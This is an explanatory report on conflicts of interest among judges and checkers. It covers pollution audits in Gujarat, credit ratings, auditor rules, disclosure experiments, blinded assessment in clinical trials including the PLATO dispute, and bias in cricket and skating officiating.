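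The evidence on two parts of the new rules, accuracy pay and back-checks, is weaker. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the economists also drew a new assignment of auditors that year, and the number of firms working under the new rules rose from 18 to 27. In the final months, firms that had recently had a back-check at a plant under the old rules reported more accurately at other such plants, apparently because they realised that someone might check those readings too.

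The economists tentatively estimated the package's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and the economists warned that auditors might collude with the back-checkers over a longer period. Since 2015, Gujarat has used software to assign auditors at random across the state. J-PAL presents this as a success for the research, but it reports no new comparison of audits with back-checks, so it's unclear whether the gains lasted.

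### What changed when issuers began to pay

In 1974 the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) stopped charging investors for its bond ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's ratings with those that Moody's gave the same bonds. Moody's ratings provide a benchmark because it had made the switch four years earlier, and a recession or a change in the kinds of bonds on sale should have affected both agencies.

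While S&P still charged investors, its bond ratings were lower than Moody's. After it switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. The increase occurred only for bonds where S&P had more to gain by pleasing the issuer, either because the expected fee was higher or because the bond was of lower quality. This makes bias a more likely explanation than a general change in S&P's methods.

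The higher ratings could also have been more accurate, if S&P had previously been too strict. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after agencies started charging issuers, they predicted defaults more accurately and earlier, relative to investor-paid agencies. Companies that pay for a rating may share more information with the agency.

Both findings can be true. An agency could raise every weak bond by one grade and still rank the bonds correctly by risk. The best way to tell generous grades from accurate ones would be to compare bonds graded before the switch with bonds given the same grade after it. If the later bonds defaulted more often in similar economic conditions, S&P had lowered its standard.

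Duflo and colleagues cite a more recent comparison, by Strobl and Xia, of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at risk, which suggests that the size of the stake also matters.

Charging investors for credit ratings doesn't remove the conflict of interest. An investor who already owns a bond benefits from a high rating, while one who has bet against it benefits from a low one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants slanted their ratings toward the paying client's position. They slanted them less when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were presumably better able to spot it.

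The agencies' worst failure came before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top grades to complex mortgage investments and later downgraded many of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024) cites a report that ratings of such products brought in 53% of Moody's revenue by early 2007. Corporate bond ratings reportedly didn't have the same problems, although issuers paid for those too. This contrast fits Skreta and Veldkamp's explanation that complex assets made inflated ratings more likely, although the large share of income may also have mattered. Defenders said the agencies had honestly expected house prices to keep rising, as many other experts did.

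### The assignment rule that never took effect

After the crisis, the US Congress considered a reform much like the random assignment in Gujarat. Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed a board of mostly large investors that would choose which agency gave each complex investment its first rating. Agencies with good records would eventually get more work. The Senate approved the plan by a large majority.

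The final version of the 2010 Dodd-Frank law was weaker. According to US Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* (2014), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to study the idea and then set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". The SEC had two years to complete the study but no deadline for the system, so it could keep considering the plan without ever formally rejecting it.

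The SEC's staff published their study in December 2012, five months late, and recommended more research. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that most market participants opposed the plan. According to Franken's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2013), an S&P representative warned at a public discussion the following May that government assignment could slow markets and disrupt the flow of capital. S&P, which dominated the market along with Moody's and Fitch, had an interest in keeping the existing system.

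The opponents also had a serious argument. The Congressional Research Service explains that an issuer unhappy with its assigned rating could have hired other agencies for additional ones. Investors would then have seen the assigned rating alongside ratings from agencies the issuer had picked. Plants in Gujarat could not turn to other auditors, because the regulator required them to use the assigned one. Congress could have reduced this problem by requiring issuers to display the assigned rating prominently and publish every other rating they had sought.

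SIFMA's *The SEC's Credit Ratings Roundtable* (2013), a statement from a financial industry association, objected that every payment model, including assignment, has its own conflicts. That is true, but it doesn't mean the conflicts are equally harmful. A small trial could have compared assigned ratings with ordinary ones, but the SEC chose not to write an assignment rule.

Two other reforms failed because they relied on the agencies' cooperation. Under one of them, the SEC made issuers share their data with agencies they hadn't hired, hoping that unpaid ratings would expose inflated ones. By the time of the staff study, this had produced only one or two ratings. An agency gained little by spending its own money to criticise companies that might otherwise become its customers.

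Dodd-Frank also made agencies legally liable for ratings in the documents that issuers give to investors. The three biggest agencies then refused to let issuers include their ratings, which threatened to shut down the market for new asset-backed investments. The SEC effectively suspended the liability for those investments, and the suspension was still in force in 2024. A penalty can't deter judges if the regulator has to withdraw it because they are too hard to replace.

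### New rules for company auditors

After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which banned audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. It also required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years. A company that hired a member of its audit team as a top financial officer had to change audit firms unless it first waited out a one-year cooling-off period. The law created a public oversight board to inspect audit firms and fine them.

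As with the package in Gujarat, it is hard to tell which of these rules made a difference, and the evidence here is weaker. Congress applied them to US-listed companies within a short period, while the scandal was still changing how auditors behaved. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of fewer consulting contracts, the cooling-off rule, inspections and the fear of ending up like Arthur Andersen.

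Partner rotation is easier to study because partners reach their five-year limit at different times, so in any year researchers can compare companies that have just changed partners with companies that haven't. Gipper, Hail and Leuz did this in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, using confidential data from the oversight board. According to CPA Practice Advisor, the study covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory partner changes between 2008 and 2014.

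On average, there was no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed with a client, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them. Rotation also burdened audit firms. Their teams worked more hours for lower fees after a change, and the firms had future partners shadow the current ones in advance. When several members of the team changed at once, the handover was more disruptive and more likely to affect quality.

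This is good evidence that the existing rule does little on average. It doesn't show that long relationships are harmless, because the partners in the sample were subject to the five-year limit, so nobody could observe the effect of a fifteen-year relationship. Partner rotation also leaves the audit firm's stake almost unchanged, because the new partner works for the same firm, which still wants to keep the client.

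Making companies change audit firms would alter that stake. Three former heads of the SEC supported this during debate on the 2002 law, but Congress didn't adopt it. Gujarat's old system shows how such a rule can fail. Firms had to stop auditing a plant after three years, but the plant chose the replacement, and a firm known for leniency could easily find other clients.

A cooling-off period similarly weakens an incentive without removing it. The wait makes it harder for an auditor to exchange a lenient verdict for an immediate reward. But an auditor who hopes for a senior job with a client may be willing to wait a year, and the rule doesn't cover every job the client could offer.

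Public inspection comes closest to the back-checks in Gujarat, but inspectors mostly examine an audit firm's files to see whether its staff did the work properly, while the engineering colleges measured the pollution again. A file can look thorough and still support the wrong conclusion. Inspectors also need the power to get the problems they find corrected. The SEC has examined rating agencies for years, and its 2024 report still listed nine cases in which agencies had not dealt adequately with conflicts of interest. These cases show that inspections can find problems, but not how many more there would be without inspections.

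### When disclosure makes advice worse

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah's *The Limits of Transparency* points out that almost every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure is easy to adopt and leaves the payments in place, but it works only if people who learn about a conflict can correct for it and if disclosing it doesn't make the judge more biased.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar. Advisers could study the jar closely, while their clients saw it only briefly and from a distance. Clients earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their clients were accurate, but others earned more when their clients guessed high. The experimenters told some of the clients in the second group about this conflict.

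Advisers with a conflict of interest gave more inflated advice when their clients knew about the conflict. Clients discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra inflation. Suppose a jar holds $18 and a conflicted adviser would normally say $21. After disclosure, the adviser says $25 and the client takes off $2. The client then guesses $23, which is further from the true amount than the adviser's usual $21.

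Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons for the extra inflation. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect clients to apply, or they may feel that exaggerating is acceptable once the client has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found support for both. It also found that clients corrected better when they saw biased and unbiased advice side by side. The comparison shows them roughly how much to subtract.

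In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used a coin-jar experiment to test whether advisers' concern for their reputations solves the problem. They concluded that compulsory disclosure could still make matters worse, and that it might be unnecessary when advisers must compete for clients. But competition helps only if clients can eventually learn which advisers were accurate and want to hire them. In Gujarat, competition had the opposite effect because the plants were the clients and wanted to pass.

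Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that some experiments found disclosure helpful when advisers face feedback, sanctions or strong norms. They doubt that these results apply outside the laboratory, because the experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. Cain isn't neutral, as his reputation is tied to the original finding that disclosure is harmful. The objection is still reasonable, since people find it easier to discount a known liar than an expert who seems sincere. But Cain's own experiments are open to the same doubt, because guessing the contents of a jar on a stranger's advice is very different from reading a professional's signed report.

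Under Gujarat's old audit system, readers did discount the auditors' reports enough. Everyone knew that the plants paid the auditors, and the regulator trusted the reports so little that its reviews were mostly a formality. Its scepticism protected it from false reassurance, but it also made an honest auditor's report no more useful than an invented one.

### Conditions for each safeguard

Pollution audits are easier to check than credit ratings, because a second person can measure the same chimney ten days later. A rating is a forecast, and investors may wait years to learn whether it was too generous. When a verdict depends on opinion, a back-check can show that two judges disagree but not which is right. The conditions below therefore apply most clearly to verdicts that someone else can check.

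| Safeguard | What it needs in order to work | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The party being judged can't replace an unwelcome verdict with one from a judge it chose | Strong for the Gujarat package, unknown for assignment alone |
| Fixed pay from a central fund | The fee covers the cost of honest work, and someone checks that work | Strong for the package, unknown for pay alone |
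| Back-checks | The checker can repeat the measurement soon afterwards and doesn't depend on the party being judged | Strong for the package, tentative for back-checks alone |
| Pay for accuracy | A trustworthy second measurement exists | Suggestive, from one change in Gujarat |
| Payment by users instead of issuers | Users want an accurate verdict more than a particular one | Mixed, from S&P's switch and one laboratory experiment |
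| Partner rotation | Unclear, since the five-year rule brought little benefit on average | Good for the US rule, silent on much longer relationships |
| Disclosure of the stake | Readers can compare the verdict with an unbiased one | Laboratory experiments that partly disagree |

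## Clinical trials: what happens when a blinded assessor rates the same patients

Medical researchers can detect bias in ratings that depend on opinion, even without knowing the right answer. Two people rate the same patients, but only one of them knows who received the new treatment. If that person consistently rates the new treatment more favorably than the other does, the knowledge has probably changed the ratings.

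### Who does what in a large trial

A large drug trial divides up work that an AI developer often does alone. The sponsor, usually the drug's maker, first writes a protocol that sets out the treatments, the number of patients and the primary outcome, which is the main result used to judge whether the drug worked. Before the first patient joins, the sponsor enters these details in a public register, as leading medical journals have required since 2005.

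Without registration, a sponsor could measure ten outcomes and present the best as the one it had always meant to test, much like best-of-N reporting. If the drug does nothing and the outcomes are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% significance test is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A sponsor can still switch outcomes after registering, but anyone can catch the switch by comparing the register with the published paper.

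Doctors called site investigators treat the patients at each participating hospital and record what happens to them. In many trials neither the doctors nor the patients know who is getting which treatment, but this is hard to arrange for surgery or psychotherapy. Many trials also use blinded adjudication, in which a central committee judges the outcomes without knowing which treatment each patient received. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* describes the usual procedure, in which the site makes a first assessment and sends the committee its evidence, such as brain scans or video. The committee's verdict normally replaces the site's in the analysis. A written charter defines what counts as a stroke or a heart attack, lists the documents the committee will see and sets out how to settle disagreements.

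A safety board still has to know who is getting which drug, in case the new one is killing people. The board is a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who see the unblinded results while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it. Its members don't treat the patients or judge the outcomes, so what they know can't affect either.

Because of the board, the sponsor also doesn't need to look at the results early. If a sponsor checked a useless drug's results at five evenly spaced points and stopped as soon as they passed the 5% test, it would have about a 14% chance of announcing a success. Trials with planned early checks therefore usually require much stronger evidence at each one.

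### The same patients, rated twice

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 trials, with 4,391 patients in total, in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, the researchers calculated the treatment's effect twice, once from each set of verdicts.

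The measure of effect was an odds ratio, which is the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) in the new treatment's group divided by the odds in the comparison group. A lower ratio favors the new treatment. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratios were 36% lower than the blinded assessors' (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%).

A few generous verdicts can produce a bias of this size. Suppose wounds fail to heal in 20 of 100 patients under standard care and in 15 of 100 with a new dressing. The odds ratio is (15/85) ÷ (20/80), or 0.71. If an unblinded nurse counts five of the new dressing's failures as healed, the ratio falls by 37%, to 0.44. The nurse has misjudged 2.5% of the 200 patients, but a dressing that prevented a quarter of failures now seems to prevent half. In the real trials, changing the verdicts on a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias.

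The unblinded assessors were lenient toward both groups. In the comparison groups, they recorded 18% fewer failures than the blinded assessors did, and in the groups that got the new treatment, they recorded 35% fewer. An assessor can therefore bias a trial without marking down the competing treatment.

The same team later reviewed trials with two other kinds of outcome, bringing the total to 51. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives the results of all three reviews.

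| Kind of outcome | Average shift in favor of the new treatment when assessors knew who got it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, such as whether a wound healed | Odds ratio 36% lower | 4% to 57% |
| A rating scale, such as the severity of an illness | 0.23 standard deviations | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Time until an event | Hazard ratio (relative rate of events) 27% lower | 7% to 43% |

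The shift on rating scales is large compared with the benefits of the treatments. In the 16 trials used to estimate it, blinded assessors found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, and the unblinded assessors' estimate was about two-thirds higher.

Because the blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients, healthier patients, a better drug or a more careful hospital would affect both sets of verdicts. But the assessors may differ in more than blinding. In some trials the blinded assessors may have worked from photographs while the unblinded ones examined the patients. If photographs are harder to judge, the blinded assessors will make more random mistakes, which tend to hide a treatment's benefit and would make fair unblinded assessors look biased. Hróbjartsson and colleagues looked for problems like this and found no clear effect on their results, but 21 trials are too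 few to rule one out.

The reviews also measure the effect of knowing which treatment a patient received, which isn't the same as the effect of having a stake in the result. Hróbjartsson and colleagues scored how involved each unblinded assessor was in the trial, as a rough measure of how much that person wanted the treatment to succeed. More involved assessors were not significantly more biased, but with so few trials this is only weak evidence that stakes don't matter. Blinding helps prevent bias from both self-interest and sincere hope.

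### Comparisons that found little bias

A much larger study, MetaBLIND, found no bias on average. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) compared blinded trials with unblinded trials of similar treatments, covering 1,153 trials in all. In the 397 trials where observers judged a subjective outcome, the odds ratios with unblinded assessors were 1.01 times those with blinded ones (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18). An average exaggeration of 36% is well outside that range.

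Hróbjartsson was the senior author of this study too, and the result is more credible because it undercut his own earlier work.

The result surprised Moustgaard and colleagues, who acknowledged that blinding may matter less than doctors believe but also offered other explanations. Unblinded trials may enrol a wider range of patients and control their treatment less closely. Such trials would tend to find smaller benefits, which could hide the assessors' bias. For many trials, the researchers also had to infer who had been blinded, and mistakes would make the two groups of trials look more alike. They could study only questions that had both blinded and unblinded trials, which excludes fields where every trial is blinded because researchers consider it essential.

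*The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review, pooled both kinds of evidence. It rated the comparisons between trials as low-certainty evidence and the comparisons within trials as moderate-certainty evidence. The within-trial comparisons suggest that unblinded assessors probably overestimate benefits.

Central committees also seem to change little on average. *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 47 trials and found that committees and site investigators produced the same average treatment effects. But site investigators are often blinded already, which leaves less bias for a committee to remove. The review concluded that committees might matter most when site investigators know who got which treatment and are likely to misclassify outcomes.

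In cancer trials, too, local doctors and blinded central readers often disagree about when a particular patient's tumour started to grow, but comparisons have generally found that the two sets of readings give similar treatment effects. However, once the local doctor decides that a tumour is growing, the patient may change treatment and stop having the trial's scans, so a central reader who disagrees has no later scans to judge. If unblinded doctors make that decision sooner for one group than for the other, central readers can't fully undo the bias.

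### Random error and bias

Two judges can disagree often without either being biased. In a stroke trial across nine European countries, local and central raters gave different disability scores in 25.8% of cases, according to *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale*. Both sets of scores still led to the conclusion that none of the three treatments clearly helped.

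Suppose a treatment cuts failures from 20 in 100 patients to 10, and a blinded assessor gets a random 10% of verdicts wrong in each group. The assessor will record about 26 failures and 18, so the treatment will seem to prevent 31% of failures instead of 50%. These random errors make the benefit look smaller, whereas the nurse doubled the dressing's apparent benefit with a quarter as many errors. The rate at which two judges agree is therefore a poor guide to whether either is biased, and it is more important to check whether their disagreements favor one side.

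The type of outcome explains part of the conflict between the studies. Assessors have a lot of discretion when judging whether a patient's movement has improved, but almost none when recording a death. In the 2012 review, the unblinded odds ratios were 45% lower for the most subjective outcomes and only 7% lower for moderately subjective ones, though that difference could be due to chance. Moustgaard and colleagues found no such pattern, so subjectivity can't be the whole explanation.

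Assessors also differ in what they hope for. In one trial in the 2012 review, the unblinded assessors favored the older, intravenous form of a drug over a new pill. Biases in opposite directions can partly cancel out in an average. Researchers may also use both blinded and unblinded assessors because they expect bias, which would make the 21 trials unusual. Both sets of findings can therefore be right. Unblinded assessors seem to bias some trials a great deal and many others hardly at all. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against correcting every unblinded trial by 36%, and expect the bias to be larger where assessors clearly prefer one result.

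### The dispute over PLATO

A blinded committee can judge only the evidence it receives, and the sponsor often controls that evidence. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet*. Academic authors had entered the data without the sponsor or a contract research company in only one of these trials.

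The best-known dispute over adjudication concerns PLATO, a trial that compared AstraZeneca's anti-clotting drug ticagrelor with an older drug, clopidogrel, in 18,624 patients. In 2009 the investigators reported that 9.8% of the ticagrelor group had a heart attack or stroke or died of vascular causes within a year, compared with 11.7% of the clopidogrel group. US patients did worse on ticagrelor. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved ticagrelor in 2011 over the objections of one of its reviewers, Thomas Marciniak.

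A blinded, formally independent committee of 51 members had reviewed more than 10,000 events, but AstraZeneca monitored the data at most sites. *Doubts over landmark heart drug trial* (Doshi, 2024), an investigation for *The BMJ*, compared the sites' verdicts with the committee's. The sites had reported heart attacks in 504 patients on ticagrelor and 548 on clopidogrel. The committee's totals were 504 and 593, which widened the gap from 44 patients to 89.

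The committee also faced major disagreements over the cause of 20 deaths, 17 of them in the clopidogrel group. In six cases, the final classification changed whether the death counted toward the primary outcome, and all six changes favored ticagrelor. If each change had been equally likely to favor either drug, the chance of all six favoring ticagrelor would have been 1 in 64.

Doshi raised the possibility that the committee had learned who was taking which drug. Ticagrelor causes more breathlessness and bleeding than clopidogrel, so a patient's file could have contained clues. But if ticagrelor really prevents heart attacks, the clopidogrel group would have had more of them for the sites to miss and the committee to find, which would explain some imbalance even with a blinded committee. It probably wouldn't explain a net increase of 45 in one group and none in the other.

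*Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results* (Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the full adjudication records. Across all kinds of event, the committee's disagreements with the sites were nearly balanced, with 2,706 favoring ticagrelor and 2,535 favoring clopidogrel. But among disagreements over events that counted toward the primary outcome, 139 favored ticagrelor and 72 favored clopidogrel. The trial had ended with 150 fewer primary-outcome events on ticagrelor than on clopidogrel. If the net shift of 67 was entirely a mistake, that difference would fall to 83.

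These critics overstate their case. They put the odds of such an imbalance arising by chance at about one in 485 trillion, but a simple coin-toss calculation gives roughly one in 200,000. Allowing for the larger number of events in the clopidogrel group would make the imbalance less improbable still. Some of their published confidence intervals don't contain the corresponding estimates. They also have a stake in the dispute. Victor Serebruany sued AstraZeneca in 2012 on the US government's behalf, under a law that gives successful whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, and his co-author Marciniak is the reviewer who had opposed approval.

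The trial's leaders, Lars Wallentin and Robert Harrington, accused their critics of cherry-picking. They defended the adjudication in Wallentin, Becker and colleagues (2014), *Review of the accumulated PLATO documentation supports reliable and consistent superiority*. To show that AstraZeneca's monitoring hadn't affected the results, they cited an analysis by "two senior academic statisticians". Doshi found that one of them, Kevin Carroll, had been AstraZeneca's chief statistician and had submitted the paper in the year he left. The paper also didn't compare all the sites AstraZeneca monitored with all those that contractors monitored, which would have been the most direct test. Carroll replied that this comparison "makes absolutely no sense" and that he had disposed of his financial interests in the company before submitting the paper.

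The US Justice Department investigated Serebruany's allegations and closed the case in 2014. It told Doshi that the allegations "lacked sufficient merit" for the government to join the lawsuit. AstraZeneca had nothing to add to its statement from the time. Eric Bates, who co-wrote the US guidelines that recommend ticagrelor, now wants them reappraised because later trials haven't shown the same benefit. But he told Medscape, in an article carried by The Hospitalist, that Wallentin and Harrington were honest scientists, and he criticized AstraZeneca's marketing instead.

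The adjudication records justify suspicion but don't prove bias. A new committee could settle much of the dispute by judging a random sample of the original files, with any clues to the treatment removed. If it agreed with the first committee, the sites had probably missed heart attacks in the clopidogrel group. If it agreed with the sites, the trial's main result would look much weaker. Someone would also have to check hospital records at a sample of the sites AstraZeneca monitored, to look for events that never reached the files.

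### What a blinded committee cannot repair

Even an unbiased committee can judge only the trial the sponsor chose to run. A 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that compiles medical evidence, pooled 75 studies of how industry funding affects research. Those studies covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Cochrane found that studies sponsored by manufacturers were about 27% more likely than others to report that the product worked, and about 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. The industry-sponsored studies were, if anything, better blinded, so poor blinding wasn't the main reason for the difference.

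One harmless explanation is that companies may pay for large trials only when a drug already looks promising. That could also help explain why *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favored the sponsor's treatment in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are high partly because successful trials attract more citations.

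The other explanations involve choices the committee doesn't make. A company can compare its drug with a weak competitor, or with too low a dose of a good one. Even if the committee then counts every heart attack correctly, the trial will make the new drug look better than it is. A company can also choose an outcome that its drug is likely to improve, such as a laboratory measurement, even if patients care more about living longer.

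The sponsor and the authors also decide what to publish. The main PLATO paper reported 905 deaths, while an internal company report listed 983. Of the 78 missing deaths, 33 occurred after the follow-up period, and the other 45 were discovered after patients had withdrawn consent. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the paper, didn't dispute the error when Doshi asked about it, but its editor doubted that correcting a 15-year-old article would make any difference.

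Registration helps with some of these problems because it also lets outsiders see when a sponsor has failed to publish a trial. It doesn't make the comparison fair, since a sponsor can register a trial that compares its treatment with a weak competitor and then follow the protocol exactly.

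## Sports officiating: what changes in the rules revealed about biased judges

Figure-skating judges can see whom they are judging, unlike a blinded committee in a clinical trial. Sports bodies have therefore tried other safeguards, including neutral officials, larger panels, anonymous marks and video review.

Sport is a good place to measure how well such safeguards work. The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad gradings produced a single total for each company, whereas *Taste or Strategy?* (Liu and Shen, 2026) analyses 206,983 sets of marks that 620 skating judges gave over ten seasons. Records show each judge's nationality, a rough guide to loyalty, and several judges mark the same performance. Governing bodies also change their rules on known dates, so researchers can compare verdicts before and after. The main difficulty is that these bodies often change several rules at once, usually after a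 scandal.

### Neutral umpires in cricket

In cricket, a batsman can be out "leg before wicket" (LBW) if the ball hits his leg and the umpire judges, within a few seconds, that it would otherwise have hit the stumps, the wooden posts behind him. Until 1994, both umpires in a Test match, an international match lasting up to five days, came from the host country. Cricket's governing body required one neutral umpire from that year and two from 2002.

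*Home bias in officiating* (Sacheti, Gregory-Smith and Paton, 2015) counted LBW decisions in 1,000 Tests played between 1986 and 2012. Each team bats up to twice in a match, and each turn is called an innings. The last column of the table adjusts for differences such as team strength, host country and innings length.

| Umpires | Matches | LBWs per innings, home team | LBWs per innings, visitors | Estimated home advantage per innings |
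|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two home | 206 | 1.32 | 1.57 | 0.28 fewer LBWs |
| One home, one neutral | 348 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 0.13 fewer |
| Two neutral | 446 | 1.46 | 1.47 | 0.08 fewer, not significant |

Sacheti and colleagues estimate the home team's advantage under two home umpires at 0.28 decisions per innings. That is one extra decision every three or four innings, although they describe it as roughly one every innings. It is still worth about one wicket to the home team every two matches, which can decide a close match.

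Home teams may bat better on familiar pitches, but that advantage shouldn't depend on who is umpiring, so the fall in the last column is a reasonable measure of the umpires' bias. Decisions on catches by the wicketkeeper, which also often require judgement, show the same pattern. *Can Awareness Reduce (and Reverse) Identity-Driven Bias in Judgement?* (Chowdhury, Jewell and Singleton, 2024) also describes home umpires as having favored home teams.

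The evidence is less decisive than the table suggests. Sacheti and colleagues report that the home advantage was significantly larger with two home umpires than with two neutral ones, but in their published estimates the difference is only about 1.7 standard errors, slightly short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Besides making umpires neutral, the 2002 reform created an elite panel of well-paid umpires who could lose their places, and three of the original eight did not have their contracts renewed in 2004. Television had also begun showing computer reconstructions of the ball's path a year before the reform. The 1994 change is a cleaner test of neutrality, but the fall from 0.28 to 0.13 could easily be due to chance.

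Neutral umpires might have helped because they had no loyalty to the home team or because they were better at ignoring its crowd. Crowds are usually largest early in a Test, yet under two home umpires the home advantage was larger in the last two innings than in the first two, and late decisions affect the result most directly. Sacheti and colleagues therefore conclude that loyalty mattered more than the crowd. They contrast this with a study of football's Champions League, which found home bias even though the referees were neutral. Appointing neutral officials removes the bias that comes from loyalty, but not necessarily the bias that comes from the crowd.

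Some commentators have called for home umpires to return because excluding them leaves fewer good umpires to choose from. A less skilled neutral umpire could make more mistakes overall, even if those mistakes favored neither side.

### The effect of a neutral colleague

When cricket's rules required only one of the two umpires to be neutral, the home umpire still made half the decisions. Fernando and George (2022) found that home umpires were less biased when they worked with a neutral colleague, although the two made their decisions independently. The improvement was temporary, so the home umpires hadn't simply learned to judge better. Fernando and George attribute the improvement to social pressure to look impartial in front of the colleague.

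The Hindu's *Does the presence of neutral umpires mitigate bias in cricket?* describes a working paper covering almost 110,000 decisions between 1877 and 2011. Umpiring pairs that included a neutral umpire gave 14% more discretionary decisions against the home team and 23% fewer against the visitors. These figures include the neutral umpires' own decisions, so they overstate how much the home umpires changed.

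Fernando and George also found that performance reviews by people the umpires couldn't see did not reduce bias. Judges who calculate their own interest should care about any review that affects their future work, whether or not they can see the reviewer. The finding fits the psychological account better, since Moore and colleagues expected more from close scrutiny by people the judge respects. It also raises a doubt about relying on back-checks alone, though the pollution auditors in Gujarat may have had more to fear from a bad review than the umpires did.

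### Who appoints the judges

Ski jumping and figure skating both use judges from the athletes' own countries, and these judges give their compatriots higher marks. The economist Eric Zitzewitz (2014), in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, argues that the sports differ because of who chooses the judges for events like the Olympics. Ski jumping's international federation chose the least biased judges, while figure skating's national federations chose the most biased.

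Judges in both sports seem to have understood what would advance their careers. Ski-jumping judges showed less national bias in minor competitions, where they still hoped to be picked for the Olympics. Skating judges showed more, perhaps because their federations were watching. National federations stand to gain from biased judges, much as the plants in Gujarat stood to gain from lenient auditors.

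When a ski jumper had a compatriot on the panel, the other four judges marked the jumper down very slightly, which cancelled the advantage from the compatriot's marks, but when a skater had one, the other judges gave higher marks as well. Skaters even benefited from having a compatriot on the panel of another event. Zitzewitz takes this as evidence of vote trading, in which judges exchange favors, and calculates that it helped skaters more than the compatriot's own marks did.

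Later research has weakened both findings. *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reviewed 68 works. In ski jumping, one study found that the evidence that judges cancel out each other's bias became much weaker after allowing for home advantage, and another found some sign that judges reinforced each other's bias. Braeunig considers vote trading largely theoretical, because nobody has found clear evidence of it in the marks.

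Liu and Shen found a simpler explanation for much of the apparent vote trading in skating. A federation may be more eager to send a judge when its skater is improving, and an improving skater gets higher marks from all judges. Before they controlled for this, a skater with a compatriot on the panel seemed to get an extra 0.27% from the other judges, measured against roughly the best score in the same kind of event that season. After they controlled for signs of form, such as earlier championship results, the figure halved and was no longer statistically significant. A smaller effect remained in the marks for artistry and skating skill, but it could come from courtesy as easily as from a deal. Their data begin in 2016, so judges may well have traded votes in the earlier period that Zitzewitz studied.

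Comparing skating with ski jumping can't prove that the method of appointing judges caused the difference, because the sports differ in many other ways. For example, ski-jumping judges mark only style, while officials measure distance separately. But judges' behavior in minor competitions supports Zitzewitz's explanation, because it matched what each sport's selectors seemed to reward.

### When skating hid the judges' names

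At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French skating judge admitted to colluding with a Russian judge over the pairs event, then retracted the admission. The International Skating Union (ISU) responded by enlarging the panels and introducing a more detailed scoring system. It also stopped revealing which judge had given which mark, and removed that information from old score sheets on its website.

Anonymity was meant to protect honest judges, but it helps only those who want to resist pressure. If nobody can see how a judge marked, the judge can promise a favor and secretly break the promise, which makes the promise worthless. Secret ballots protect voters from bribery in the same way. A judge who is happy to favor a compatriot will do so without a deal, and anonymity makes that judge harder for journalists and rival teams to catch.

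Zitzewitz found that judging biases were about 20% larger after the ISU introduced anonymity. This is evidence against the reform, but the scoring system changed too, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of hiding names. The result also depends on the unit of measurement. Braeunig measures the combined effect of national bias and vote trading as a share of the normal spread among judges' marks, and by that measure it fell from 17.8% under the old system to 13.7% under the new one. Anonymity did not remove the bias, but whether it made the bias worse is less certain.

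The ISU also began dropping the marks of three of the 12 judges, chosen at random. This didn't reduce bias on average, since a biased judge was no more likely to be dropped than an honest one. It only made the results more random, and a statistician found that in one case the random choice had changed who won a medal.

The ISU ended judges' anonymity in 2016. *Judging the Judges* (2018) attributes the reversal to dubious judging at the 2014 Olympics in Sochi. According to Liu and Shen, in the first two seasons with named marks, judges scored their compatriots higher than the rest of the panel did, by 2.43% of the scale. The gap later fell to 1.92% and then to 1.44%. On a 200-point scale, a gap of 1.44% adds about 3 points to one judge's score, or a third of a point to the average of nine judges.

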